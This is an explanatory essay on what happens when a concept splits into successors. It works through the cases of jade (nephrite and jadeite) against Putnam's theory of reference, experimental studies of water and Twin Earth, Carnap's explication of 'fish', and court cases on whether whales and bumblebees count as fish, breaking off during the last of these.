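# When one concept splits into several: which successor keeps the word and its role

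## What it means for a concept to split

A concept splits when two or more concepts replace it and differ in at least some of the cases they cover. This is also called fission, and the new concepts are the old one's successors. "Mother" is an everyday example. Until recently, the woman who produced the egg always carried the child, and she normally raised the child too. With egg donation and surrogacy, three different women can do these three things, and the older use of the word doesn't settle which of them is the mother. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, take the case from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks it fruitless to ask which woman is the "real" mother. Judges and doctors still need some kind of answer, because custody, inheritance and medical history all used to depend on who the mother was.

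After a concept splits, people have one old word, several successor concepts, and the laws, explanations and habits that relied on the old concept. There is more than one way to assign the word and these laws, explanations and habits to the successors.

### Word, concept, extension, reference, function

A word belongs to a language, so "dog" and "Hund" are different words. Philosophers dispute what a concept is. In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2020) describes having the concept of a dog as having a cluster of abilities: telling dogs from other things, storing information about them, and answering questions about them. A vet and a child both have the concept, though the vet can answer far more questions.

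The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "dog" is the set of all dogs. Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for. The name "Venus" refers to a single object. A general word such as "gold" refers to a kind of stuff, and its extension is all the samples of that kind.

A concept's function, or purpose, is what having the concept does, or is meant to do, for the people who use it. Haslanger adopts a test from the philosopher Amie Thomasson, which is to look for something the concept lets people do that they could not do, or not do as well, without it.

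Function and extension can vary independently. In an example that Haslanger discusses, "water" and "H2O" have the same extension, but thinking of the stuff as water places it among drinks such as juice and coffee, while thinking of it as H2O places it among chemicals such as salt and oxygen. The metre, by contrast, has kept its function, which is to supply a stable unit that everybody can share, while its extension has changed. Since 1798 standard-setters have fixed its length at least six times, using different devices, and these changes very slightly altered which lengths count as a metre. Haslanger thinks it reasonable to count this as one concept whose content changed, though she allows that someone with other questions in mind might count differently.

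A concept also has a role, which is the set of explanations, laws, rules and values that involve it. This role can stop matching the concept's function, which is what the concept is for, because people who first needed a concept for one purpose may later use it in a tax code or a proverb.

A concept splits when people come to need several successors in place of it, at least for some purposes, and the successors lead to conflicting answers about some cases. Revision and subdivision are different. When the metre was revised, each new definition replaced the last, and only one was in force at a time. The American Kennel Club subdivides dogs into some 190 breeds, and Haslanger's neighbour, who finds dogs annoying, divides them into yippy ones and scary ones. Nobody asks which breed is the true dog, since "dog" still applies to all of them in both schemes.

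### Why concepts split

A concept usually splits because several features coincided in every case anyone knew. While the features coincide, speakers have no need to choose which one the word goes with, and their usage doesn't show a choice. Shapiro and Roberts describe the coincidence as a presupposition of normal use, meaning that speakers take it for granted and assume their listeners do too.

New cases can break the presupposition, as egg donation did, but a new theory can also break it without any odd case, as happened with "simultaneous" in physics. Before 1905 the word stood for a relation between two events, which either happened at the same time or did not. Einstein argued that two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference (roughly, the standpoint of an observer in steady motion) but not in another, with neither observer mistaken. In physics the relation therefore needs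 a third term, the frame. Outside physics, as Shapiro and Roberts note, people still use the word for a relation between two events and probably always will, unless situations that call for relativity become part of everyday life.

A closer look at familiar samples can have the same effect, as when chemists found that jade is two minerals. Scientists also often carry a concept into a new field before they know how it will apply there. Gouvêa and Brigandt's *Conceptual Change*, a survey of historical and philosophical work on scientific concepts, reports the philosopher Rose Novick's argument that many multiple meanings arise this way. Researchers extend a concept, find that it now covers things of different kinds, and end up with fragments. Novick thinks the fragments persist because removing them would take more trouble than it saves, and because people are good at working out from context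 which meaning a speaker has in mind. She doubts that they persist because they help anyone.

A word has open texture, in the sense the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945, if there could be an object such that neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies to it. His German phrase for this translates as "the porosity of concepts". Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, and asked whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. He also imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. On his account, speakers can remedy vagueness by agreeing on a boundary, for example that a man counts as tall from 1.835 metres upwards, but they cannot remedy open texture this way because they do not know in advance where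 the gap will appear.

Philosophers disagree about how far open texture extends. On a view that goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, which today means atomic number 79. In that case Waismann's strange substance either is gold or is not, and scientists can find out. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that what counts as an important division in nature varies from one science to another. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann never properly separates points about meaning from points about knowledge. There may be no answer to whether a word applies to a new case, or there may be an answer that nobody yet knows, and the two situations look the same to a speaker.

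Open texture does not make a word defective. Shapiro and Roberts distinguish clarity from precision. A word is clear if it is defined well enough for the situations in which people use it, and precise only if it is settled what the word applies to in every conceivable situation. "Mother" was clear for centuries without ever being precise.

### Three questions about a split

People who argue about a split are often arguing about different things:

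1. What did the word apply to before the split?
2. Which successor keeps the word afterwards?
3. Which successor takes over the old role in explanations, laws and values?

Whether earlier speakers said something true depends partly on what the word applied to when they used it, and that may have no definite answer. Waismann thought that even asking whether a word has changed its meaning relies on an expression that is too blurred, because "same meaning" itself has borderline cases.

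Which successor keeps the word depends on later usage, which can be settled by habit, a committee or whoever has the most influence. Gouvêa and Brigandt cite work on the label "natural", where the arrival of lab-grown food ingredients sets off a struggle for control of a word that shoppers like. A successor takes over the old concept's role when people in practice put it into the statute, textbook or moral rule in place of the old one.

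An invented case separates the three. The people of a fishing village use the word "sorrin" for a blue shellfish that grows on their own rocks. They distinguish it from other shellfish because it is the only one they know that is safe to eat raw in summer. A village rule permits only sorrin at summer feasts, and when a guest falls ill, people ask whether he really ate sorrin. Then traders bring shellfish from another coast. Some are blue and make people ill, and others are grey and harmless.

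The villagers now need two concepts, one for blue shellfish and one for shellfish that are safe to eat raw in summer. Colour is easy to see, and everyone already says "sorrin" at the sight of a blue shell, so the blue ones keep that word. The villagers coin "cleanshell" for the safe ones, and the concept of safe shellfish takes over the role that the old concept had. They rewrite the rule to permit only cleanshell at feasts, and when a guest falls ill they ask whether he ate cleanshell.

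A separate question is whether "sorrin" already applied to the harmful blue shellfish on the far coast before the traders came. Perhaps it did, because any villager would have called them sorrin on sight, or perhaps it didn't, because the villagers would have withdrawn the word once the shellfish made them ill. It may have referred only to the local species, in which case neither successor applies to exactly the same things, or past use may not have settled the question. Whichever of these is right, the villagers can divide up the word and the role just as they did.

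The role can split too. If the village also had a song about the colour of sorrin, or a trade in blue dye, the concept of blue shellfish would take over that part of the role.

In real life the word and the role are harder to separate, because each tends to bring the other with it. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, an essay on the deliberate design and revision of concepts, Chalmers (2020) argues that an old word has fixed roles, so a new concept attached to it easily takes on those roles. Legislators could introduce "civil union" to play some of the roles of marriage for same-sex couples, but the new term would lack the associations, legal roles and power already built into "marriage". Chalmers also holds that for theoretical purposes it doesn't matter whether a theorist redefines the old word or introduces a new one, since she can say the same things either way.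 The choice matters to ordinary people, unlike ideal reasoners, because they have strong associations with particular words.

### What can happen to the word

Shapiro and Roberts list three ways speakers can respond to an unforeseen case. They can decide whether the word applies to it, let the word vary in meaning, or coin new terms. When a concept has several successors, there are five outcomes to distinguish.

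1. One successor keeps the word, and the others need new names. Astronomers tried to bring this about for "planet" in 2006.
2. All the successors share the word as an umbrella term, which applies to whatever any of them covers. "Jade" works this way for its two minerals.
3. Each successor takes a qualified form of the word, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". The philosopher Ned Block did the same for consciousness in 1995, when he separated access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness.
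4. The word varies with context, so that on each occasion it expresses only one of the successors. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a botanist groups them with oranges, and each uses whatever classification suits the work.
5. Speakers retire the word and use only the successors' names. The proposal to do this is eliminativism about the term.

These can occur side by side. A doctor may write "gestational mother" in the notes and say plain "mother" at the bedside, relying on the patient to understand which woman she means.

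Philosophers of science disagree about whether to keep using a word that has several meanings. Pluralists think scientists may legitimately do so, while eliminativists want to replace the word with more precisely defined subconcepts (Haueis 2022, *Revising scientific concepts with multiple meanings*). Eliminativists worry that two researchers may use one word in slightly different senses and argue for years without noticing. *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts* (Haueis 2021) defends, against the eliminativists, words such as "hardness" in materials science, whose uses vary with the scale, the measuring technique and the kind of material.

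Retirement also comes in a milder form. "Cortical column" named a vertical band of functionally similar neurons, which neuroscientists once took to be the building block of the neocortex. According to Gouvêa and Brigandt, some key techniques proved unreliable in new brain areas, and some of the properties meant to distinguish columns varied too much or were irrelevant to researchers' goals. Neuroscientists no longer organise research around the term, but Haueis would keep it as a warning against earlier researchers' errors.

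### The function rule

One simple rule for predicting which of these outcomes will occur is that the successor that performs the original function inherits the word. The rule is appealing because people keep a word that is useful for some purpose, and if only one successor still serves that purpose, the word would seem to belong with it.

Chalmers's account of "belief" is close to the rule. In 1998 he and Andy Clark argued that a man called Otto, who stores in a notebook what other people store in memory, believes what the notebook contains. They could have called the wider category that includes Otto's case "e-belief", but they thought that it plays the most important roles associated with "belief" and that "belief" therefore already refers to it. Chalmers's account is based on roles and the rule on function, and the two may favour different successors.

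His example also shows that the rule can be read in more than one way. He and Clark read it as a claim about what the word applied to all along. It can also be read as a prediction about which successor speakers will go on calling by the old name, or as a recommendation about which one they should. In the village, the function of "sorrin" was to pick out shellfish that are safe to eat raw in summer, and the concept that now does this is called "cleanshell". The rule therefore fails there as a prediction. As a recommendation, it implies that the villagers should have moved the old word to the safe shellfish and found a new one for the blue ones.

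Either way, applying the rule requires describing the function without simply repeating the word. Herman Cappelen, whose criticism of appeals to function Haslanger answers, says that "salmon" is useful because people can use it to talk about salmon, and that there is little more to say. If the only function of "sorrin" was to let the villagers talk about sorrin, the rule gives them no reason to prefer the safe shellfish to the blue.

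## Jade: two minerals that share one word

Jewellers, archaeologists and museum curators still use the word "jade" for both nephrite and jadeite, although the two stones differ in chemistry and crystal structure. The case is well known in philosophy because a leading theory of reference seems to predict that speakers would not apply the word to whichever stone they met second. It also tests the function rule, since both stones may do the job that the old concept did.

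### Nephrite, jadeite and their names

Barnes (2018), in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context*, dates the first nephrite ornaments of Neolithic China, slit earrings from the north-east, to about 6000 BC. Hughes and colleagues (2000), in *Burmese Jade*, report that jade in China was generally nephrite until at least the 13th century AD, and that the most important source lay near Khotan, in the far west of the country. People in Japan were using jadeite in the sixth millennium BC, but Japanese jadeite never travelled further west than Korea. Small amounts of Burmese jadeite reached China from the 13th century, but merchants began to import it commercially only after 1784. By then Chinese carvers had been working nephrite for more than seven thousand years. The finest Burmese jadeite, which polished to a translucent green, became a favourite at the palace, and people called it "imperial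 jade".

The French chemist Alexis Damour distinguished the two minerals. In 1846 he made the first chemical analysis of nephrite and found that it was an amphibole, one of a large family of silicate minerals. In 1860 British and French troops sacked the Summer Palace in Beijing, and many of the jade objects they stole ended up in Europe. Damour analysed jade again and found that the intensely green stones differed chemically from the white and pale green nephrite. *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, an article on the Chinese jade trade, recounts that he named the new mineral jadeite in 1863.

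Barnes compares the two stones as follows. The formulas are idealised and leave out the trace elements that can affect colour.

| | Nephrite | Jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Main minerals | tremolite, actinolite | jadeite |
| Formula | Ca2(Mg,Fe)5Si8O22(OH)2 | NaAlSi2O6 |
| Mineral group | calcium amphibole | sodium pyroxene |
| Fabric | matted short fibres, silky | interlocking blocky crystals |
| Density (g/cm3) | 2.9–3.01 | 3.3–3.6 |
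| Hardness (Mohs scale) | 6–6.5 | 6–7 |

Silicon and oxygen are the only elements in both formulas. Jadeite is harder, meaning more difficult to scratch, while nephrite is tougher, meaning more difficult to break. Strictly speaking, nephrite is a rock and jadeite is a mineral, and geologists call rock made mainly of jadeite "jadeitite".

The European names came from a series of mistakes. "Nephrite" derives from the Greek word for kidney. A 16th-century Spanish doctor wrongly believed that people in Mesoamerica treated kidney disease with their jade, which was a pyroxene like the Burmese stone. In *Broken Bangle*, a history of jade's names, Liu, Hughes and colleagues say that Damour gave the name "nephrite" to the Chinese amphibole because he thought it was the same stone as the Mesoamerican one. In a passage from *The contingencies of ambiguity* (2007), reprinted in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou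 Jade Market Puzzle*, the philosopher Ian Hacking traces the name further back, to A. G. Werner's mineral classification of 1791. He notes that German speakers had long used "Nierenstein" both for a stone that was good for the kidneys and for kidney stones.

Translators usually render the Chinese word *yu* as "jade". The Burmese stone also had its own Chinese name, *fei cui*, which Liu and colleagues say was in use before Damour named the mineral.

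### Putnam's theory

On an older view of meaning, a speaker associates a word such as "water" with certain properties, and the word applies to whatever has them. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke attacked this view in the 1970s. Putnam proposed instead that "water" applies to anything that is the same liquid as the water around here. Speakers identify the liquid through samples, but whether something else is the same liquid depends on facts they may not know, such as its chemical composition. *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's* (Hacking, 2007) sets out Putnam's view at length. Philosophers call this kind of theory externalist.

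Putnam counted two samples as the same liquid if they share the same important physical properties. He thought these were normally what the liquid is ultimately made of and how its parts combine to produce its look and taste. When Archimedes called something gold, he was claiming that it had the same hidden structure as an ordinary piece of local gold, though he couldn't have described that structure. Putnam also included a stereotype in a word's meaning, a set of common beliefs about the kind, such as that water is clear and drinkable. These beliefs may be mistaken, and they don't determine what the word applies to.

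Putnam supported the theory with a thought experiment about a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst like water but is a different compound, XYZ. He concluded that this liquid is not water. Before anyone knew chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what each called "water" and still have referred to different liquids.

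Jade looks like an exception, since one word covers two structures. According to Levy (2004), in a review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Putnam explained this by saying that Chinese speakers had applied their word to samples of both minerals from the beginning, so it refers to both. English speakers had only samples of H2O when they used "water", so that word refers to H2O alone.

### LaPorte's argument

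In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), Joseph LaPorte says he thinks Putnam got the history wrong. He accepts that people often introduce a word for a kind by pointing to samples, but denies that scientists later discover what the word applied to all along. In his view, scientists often find that the samples belong to several kinds, any of which the word might stand for, and then refine the word's meaning by choosing among them.

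His argument from jade, as Levy reports it, has these steps:

1. For thousands of years the Chinese word for jade referred only to nephrite.
2. Chinese craftsmen knew nephrite so well that when jadeite arrived they immediately recognised it as a different mineral, although its properties were very similar.
3. They were therefore in the position of a visitor to Twin Earth, who knows that the liquid in front of her resembles water but has a different structure.
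4. If Putnam is right, they should have declined to call the new stone jade.
5. After a period of debate and uncertainty, they extended the word to it.
6. They made no error in doing so, and they would have made none if they had refused.

LaPorte concludes that the same word can apply to two things with different structures. By the same reasoning, people who found XYZ could have decided to call it water. He thinks the facts often permit more than one good classification, so somebody has to choose between them. But some classifications are plainly wrong, and nobody could rightly have decided that whales are rodents.

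Sharing a structure is not enough for stones to share a name either, as LaPorte shows. People originally applied "topaz" only to a yellow stone, then extended it to blue stones with basically the same microstructure. "Ruby", however, applies only to red stones, even though stones of other colours have the same microstructure. LaPorte treats both outcomes as legitimate decisions. He has also imagined a planet with an ocean of deuterium oxide, which has a heavier form of hydrogen in place of the usual one, and he argues that chemists did not discover that this substance is a kind of water. Massimi's *Dwatery ocean* (2012) disputes his treatment of that case.

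The jade argument depends mostly on its sixth step. The decision to call jadeite "jade" determined what the word would apply to afterwards, but it is weaker evidence of what the word had applied to before. A defender of Putnam can say that the word once referred only to nephrite and that Chinese speakers then widened its meaning. LaPorte would reply that the earlier use was vague about jadeite (an instance of open texture), so either calling jadeite "jade" or refusing to would have been consistent with it. The debate and uncertainty among Chinese speakers fit his reply, since they would have had less to argue about if they had taken the old meaning to exclude jadeite. But this doesn't prove him right, because people also argue about questions that have definite answers.

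Levy has a different objection. If Chinese speakers kept distinguishing the two stones, then calling both of them jade may mean no more than calling koalas "bears", which English speakers do without believing that a koala is a bear. The separate name *fei cui* gives this objection some support, but the comparison fits present usage less well. Someone who calls a koala a bear will usually withdraw the word when a zoologist objects, whereas Barnes, who knows the mineralogy, classes both nephrite and jadeite as "true jades" and keeps "false jade" for other stones.

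The first step is also open to doubt. Barnes says *yu* traditionally referred to beautiful stones worthy of being made into ritual objects and ornaments. If it always had this broad sense, it already covered jadeite when the stone arrived, and nobody had to extend it. The case would then not be a counterexample to Putnam, because *yu* would never have been a word for a stone with a particular structure. The geologist Wen Guang's account suits LaPorte better. Wen held that *yu* originally applied only to tremolite, the main mineral in much nephrite, and complained in 1989 that people had since broadened the word until it was meaningless.

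Putnam's explanation may work better for the European word than for the Chinese one. If Europeans took Mesoamerican jadeite and Chinese nephrite for the same stone, as *Broken Bangle* suggests, their samples included both minerals before Damour told them apart.

### Hacking and Longy

Hacking accepts LaPorte's basic point that Putnam's own example deserves a closer look. He describes *The contingencies of ambiguity* as expanding on LaPorte's discussion of jade, and he thinks the full history of the word "verges on the bizarre". He uses it to illustrate Kripke's remark that a word can shift from one real reference to another, extending the remark from proper names to the names of minerals. He concludes more generally that naming, and the historical links between old and new uses of a name, depend on accident far more than most theorists of reference admit.

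Hacking argues that Putnam's theory never relied on essences. Philosophers often credit Kripke and Putnam together with the view that scientists discover the essences of kinds, which LaPorte's book opposes. But Putnam said that importance is relative to interests, so which properties make two samples "the same liquid" can vary with the people asking. Hacking's example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid that dissolves gold, which neither acid can do alone. For the alchemists who prized it, a sample counted as the same liquid if it could dissolve gold, and the exact proportions of the acids didn't matter much.

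The same reasoning could apply to jade. If carvers and their customers cared about polish, colour and hardness, jadeite matched nephrite in the properties that mattered to them, and Putnam could accept that it was the same stone for their purposes. This answers LaPorte's objection, but it weakens the original argument about water, because most people want water for drinking or washing, and XYZ would serve them well. *Externalism without Essentialism* makes the related argument that once Putnam gave up Kripke's commitment to essences, his theory could no longer support his own verdict on Twin Earth.

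Another response is to keep the theory and widen the notion of a natural kind, roughly a grouping that exists in nature rather than one people have put together arbitrarily. Longy (2018), in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, notes that "jade" showed all the features of a natural-kind word until the 1860s, yet now applies to two chemical kinds without distinction. She argues that existing accounts of the case are inconsistent, and that LaPorte's appeal to open texture doesn't remove the inconsistency. She says the theories' own main principles imply that today's "jade" is still a natural-kind word, so jade has to be a natural kind. Longy therefore distinguishes scientific natural kinds, such as nephrite and jadeite, from common natural kinds, such as jade. A common kind is more than a mere class because people can use it in many inferences and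 explanations.

Barnes's account of carving gives an example of such an inference. Craftsmen can shape many silicate stones by chipping them, but they have to wear true jade down slowly with abrasives. Somebody who knows only that a block is true jade can predict that carving it will take a long time. The prediction holds for both minerals, though their crystals fit together in different ways. Longy's common kind is therefore useful to a carver planning his work, who doesn't need the separate explanations of the two minerals that a mineralogist would want.

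### How people classify substances

Philosophers long assumed that ordinary speakers share Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested this with stories about water, gold and tigers. Each of 600 people recruited online read one story. In one version, the newly found thing looked and behaved like the familiar kind but had a different inner structure. In the other, both its structure and its appearance were different. Participants chose among three statements: that the thing belongs to the kind, that it does not, or that in one sense it does and in another it ultimately does not.

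The answers of the 391 people who passed two comprehension checks were as follows for the version with the same appearance:

| | Yes in one sense, no in another | Simply yes | Simply no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter gave Putnam's answer about water. When the appearance differed as well as the structure, between 69% and 81% simply said no, so participants were willing to reject a thing outright.

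Some people may have chosen the middle option because they found the case borderline. To check, Tobia and colleagues asked another 182 participants to rate the two halves of the statement separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). With the same appearance, the average was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for the claim that there is a sense in which it truly is not. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, the second only slightly, and the researchers concede that this is moderate agreement. They propose also asking whether people would say that a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall in one sense and not in another. If so, the answers about water might reflect a single standard with an unclear boundary, rather than the two separate standards that Tobia and colleagues see.

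In their other experiments, the researchers gave people a reason to care about the answer. They told some of 456 participants that a university science department had to supply its students with water for a practical test, and told others that a town forbade residents to create pools of water without approval. They used similar stories about gold and tigers. People were more willing to count the new substance or animal as a member of the kind under the town's rule than under the department's. The same pattern appeared with genetically modified salmon, which participants more readily called salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. This was true of both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale.

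In three experiments, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019), in *Reports from Twin Earth*, also found that both appearance and underlying nature matter, but they describe the pattern differently. People's judgments came in degrees, and a new sample counted as a member of the kind to the extent that it resembled the standard samples. This is equally a problem for Putnam's theory and for a theory that appearance alone decides membership. It also fits less well with the idea that "water" has two separate senses.

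A person's training also makes a difference. In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt found that people judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, although they call only salt water "water". In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) repeated her studies online in Italy, with chemists as well as laypeople. They registered their plans in advance and, apart from the change of language, used Malt's exact methods in three of their five experiments. H2O was part, but not all, of the chemists' concept of water, and composition influenced which sentences about water they found acceptable. They also describe a study in which Edouard Machery and colleagues put a version of the water story to people in ten countries. Indonesian and Indian participants gave less weight to hidden structure than Americans did, and more educated participants gave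 it more weight.

All of these studies ask people to judge a described case or give a rating. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, argue that researchers should instead test theories of reference against how people use words. The history of jade provides such evidence, because merchants and carvers applied the word to stones they were buying and cutting. The experiments still make their use of the word less surprising. If people commonly let both structure and appearance count, and lean towards one or the other depending on the task, then a mineralogist can insist on "nephrite" and "jadeite" in the laboratory and still say "jade" in a shop.

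### What jade was for

According to Barnes, people in China valued jade as a symbol of rank, power, morality, wealth and immortality. Kings granted jades to nobles as marks of rank, and nobles later exchanged them as payment. Aristocrats were buried in jade masks and, later, jade suits, which may have been meant to protect the dead. The scholar Xu Shen matched five qualities of the stone to virtues: lustre to charity, sound to wisdom, hardness to courage, smoothness to equity and translucence to rectitude. Jade also became a better status symbol because shaping it by slow abrasion raised its price until only the elite could afford it.

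Jadeite arrived too late for some of these uses. Burial jades had declined suddenly in the later Han dynasty, more than fifteen centuries before 1784, perhaps because religious Daoism offered the dead a paradise outside the tomb. The remaining uses were mainly carving, ornament, prestige and trade, and jadeite served all of them. It was hard, slow to work and, at its best, translucent. The palace's liking for the green stone shows that it could be as prestigious as nephrite.

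Nephrite and jadeite both did the old job, so the function rule doesn't favour either. The rule extends naturally to let them share the word, as they do, but whether it gives that result depends on how one describes the job. If jade was for making beautiful ornaments, many other stones could do it too. Wen Guang and Jing Zhichun analysed 268 Neolithic objects that archaeologists had catalogued as *yu* and found that 204 were nephrite, while the other 64 were made of 21 other rocks and minerals. If jade was for making ornaments that displayed months of labour, few stones besides the two true jades qualify. Quartz, for instance, is excluded because a craftsman can chip it into shape, even though it is harder than nephrite. The second description gives the right answer, but someone who already knew the answer could easily choose the description to fit it.

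Topaz and ruby are harder for the rule to explain. People wear and trade both as gems, and a blue stone can serve that purpose as well as a yellow or red one, yet "topaz" spread to new colours and "ruby" did not. Perhaps ruby buyers specifically want red. Jewellers may also not need "ruby" for blue stones of the same mineral because those have their own name, sapphire. Jade counts against this second reason as a general explanation, because the name *fei cui* was available for the Burmese stone and people still call it jade.

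Sellers and buyers may also use a word for different purposes. In 2010 the milky white nephrite known as "mutton fat" jade, traditionally from the Hetian area around Khotan, sold for US$3,000 an ounce, more than gold. Barnes reports a tendency to call any white nephrite of this type "Hetian jade", wherever it comes from. This doesn't matter to a customer who just wants a beautiful white stone, but a customer who is paying for a stone from Hetian may not get one.

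## Fish: one word with different extensions in zoology, trade and law

Speakers widened "jade" to include a second stone, while zoologists narrowed "fish" from water animals in general to one sort of vertebrate. Most English speakers eventually adopted the zoologists' use, but merchants and legislators continued to use the word more broadly. American courts twice had to decide which use applied, in cases two centuries apart.

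### From water animal to gilled vertebrate

English speakers once called almost anything that lived in water a fish, and this usage survives in "starfish", "crayfish" and "shellfish". According to *Are humans apes, monkeys, primates or hominims?*, a blog post on animal names, the word even covered swans, geese and crocodiles. The philosopher John Dupré, in *Are Whales Fish?*, quotes the 18th-century writer Oliver Goldsmith, who thought it wisest to go along with people who called the whale, the limpet, the tortoise and the oyster fishes.

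The German word for a whale is *Walfisch*, "whale-fish". An etymologist writing for Oxford University Press (2024) takes such compounds as a sign that people probably thought whales were very big fish. But the compounds are equally consistent with people knowing that whales were unlike herring and using one word for both.

Anatomists gave zoologists the reason to stop classing whales as fish. An interview in Cabinet (2007) with the historian D. Graham Burnett describes the change as a triumph of comparative anatomy in the late 18th and early 19th centuries. Whales have fins, as fish do, but the bones inside are like those of a human hand. Whales also breathe air and suckle their young, so zoologists put them with the mammals and kept "fish" for cold-blooded vertebrates with gills.

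### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used this change to illustrate what he called explication. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described it as replacing a familiar but inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. His explicandum was "fish" in its older sense, which he took to mean roughly "animal living in water". He borrowed the Latin word "piscis" for the explicatum and defined it as a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout its life.

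Carnap gave four criteria for a good explicatum:

1. **Similarity.** People can use it in most of the cases where they used the old concept, though considerable differences are allowed.
2. **Exactness.** Its rules of use are precise enough to give it a place in a system of scientific concepts.
3. **Fruitfulness.** It figures in many general statements, such as laws or theorems.
4. **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

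According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the new concept relevant to the old one's context, and the other three criteria make the replacement worthwhile. Fruitfulness was the main reason for adopting "piscis". Knowing only that an animal lives in water tells you little else about it, since a whale, an oyster and a herring differ in their skeletons, their blood and the way they breathe. Animals that meet the narrower definition share many more features, so zoologists can make more generalizations about them.

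A concept of fish that still included whales would have been more similar to the old one but less fruitful, and Carnap gave no formula for weighing similarity against fruitfulness. The choice depends on what people want the concept for. Zoologists wanted to generalise about animals' bodies, but a harbour master might reasonably have chosen differently.

Carnap also thought that people who called whales fish were quite right in the older sense of the word, so zoologists had not refuted their belief. Zoologists changed a rule of language, although discoveries about animals gave them reasons to do so.

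The new rule also fit some fish poorly. Dupré points out that some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the surrounding water, so they hardly count as cold-blooded. The lungfish *Protopterus* gets only 10% of its oxygen through its gills, and Dupré doubts that its descendants would stop being fish if they lost their gills altogether.

### Fish and the tree of life

Since Darwin, biologists have increasingly classified animals by descent. Many want every named group to be a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants, but fish in the narrow zoological sense do not form one.

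The ancestors of lampreys and hagfish split off early from those of the jawed vertebrates. Among the jawed vertebrates, sharks and rays then separated from the bony fish, and the bony fish divided into two lines. One line led to salmon, tuna and most other living fish. The other led to coelacanths, lungfish and all the land vertebrates, including the mammals that gave rise to whales. A salmon is therefore more closely related to a human than to a shark, and a lungfish is more closely related to a human than to a salmon.

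Any complete branch of the evolutionary tree that contains both sharks and salmon must also contain frogs, people and whales. Biologists call a group "paraphyletic" if it is a branch with part removed, and fish are the vertebrates with the land animals and their descendants removed. According to a letter to the journal Inference, biologists sometimes nickname the whole branch of jawed vertebrates, including humans, "fish", because anybody who saw an early member swimming would call it one.

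Descent therefore can't justify the familiar lesson that whales aren't fish. A teacher can still say that whales lack gills, the kind of reason the anatomists had before Darwin, but she is then sorting animals by their features, not by ancestry alone.

### *Maurice v. Judd* (1818)

A jury in New York City considered the anatomists' classification in December 1818. To protect the public from contaminated oil, the state legislature required sellers of fish oil to have it gauged, inspected and branded. Inspectors could collect a penalty of $25 for each uninspected barrel. James Maurice, an inspector, sued Samuel Judd for the penalty because Judd had bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil. Judd admitted the facts and argued only that whale oil was not fish oil.

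The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* summarises the evidence. Maurice's lawyers showed that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and they cited scripture in support. New Yorkers generally called any sea creature a fish, though New Englanders, for whom whales were important quarry, tended to distinguish whales from fish. One of the lawyers, William Sampson, presented the case as a contest between ordinary people and an ivory-tower scholar, Samuel Latham Mitchill. Mitchill, a professor of natural history and former US senator, testified for Judd that a whale "is no more a fish than a man".

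The jury found for Maurice after 15 minutes. Judd asked for a new trial, but Richard Riker, the presiding judge, knew that a new fish oil bill was pending and put off his decision. Legislators then limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker took this as implicit confirmation that the earlier law had covered whale oil and refused the new trial. Maurice resigned because he thought a post limited to liver oil had too little value.

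Riker's inference is doubtful. Legislators may narrow a law because they have changed their minds or because a court has misread it. Peter Sharpe, the legislator who got the original law passed, had wanted it to cover fish oil only in the narrow sense. The verdict is better evidence of how New Yorkers talked than of what Sharpe intended.

Mitchill's testimony had little to do with either, or with the purpose of the law. Nobody could learn from a whale's anatomy whether buyers of whale oil needed protection from contamination as much as buyers of cod oil did.

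### *Almond Alliance v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022)

New York's legislators had left "fish" undefined. California's had defined it, and the result was stranger. The judgment is the California Court of Appeal's *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), and the reasoning that made a bumblebee a fish runs as follows:

1. Under the California Endangered Species Act of 1984, the state's Fish and Game Commission can protect a native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant".
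2. The act contains no definition of "fish", but the general definitions in the Fish and Game Code apply unless the context requires otherwise.
3. In section 45 of the code, "fish" means a wild fish, mollusk, crustacean, invertebrate or amphibian, or a part, spawn or ovum of one.
4. A bumblebee is an invertebrate.

Until 1969 the definition covered only wild fish, mollusks and crustaceans. Legislators then added invertebrates and amphibians so that the commission could regulate the harvest of animals such as starfish, sea urchins, sponges, worms and frogs. The 1984 act, by contrast, was meant to save species from extinction, whether or not anybody harvested them.

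Officials had disagreed about insects even before then. In 1980, under an earlier law, the commission voted to list three butterflies and the Trinity bristle snail, which lives on land. The state's Office of Administrative Law rejected the list, saying that insects were not fish or any other kind of animal the law protected. The commission resubmitted the list without the butterflies, and the snail gained protection.

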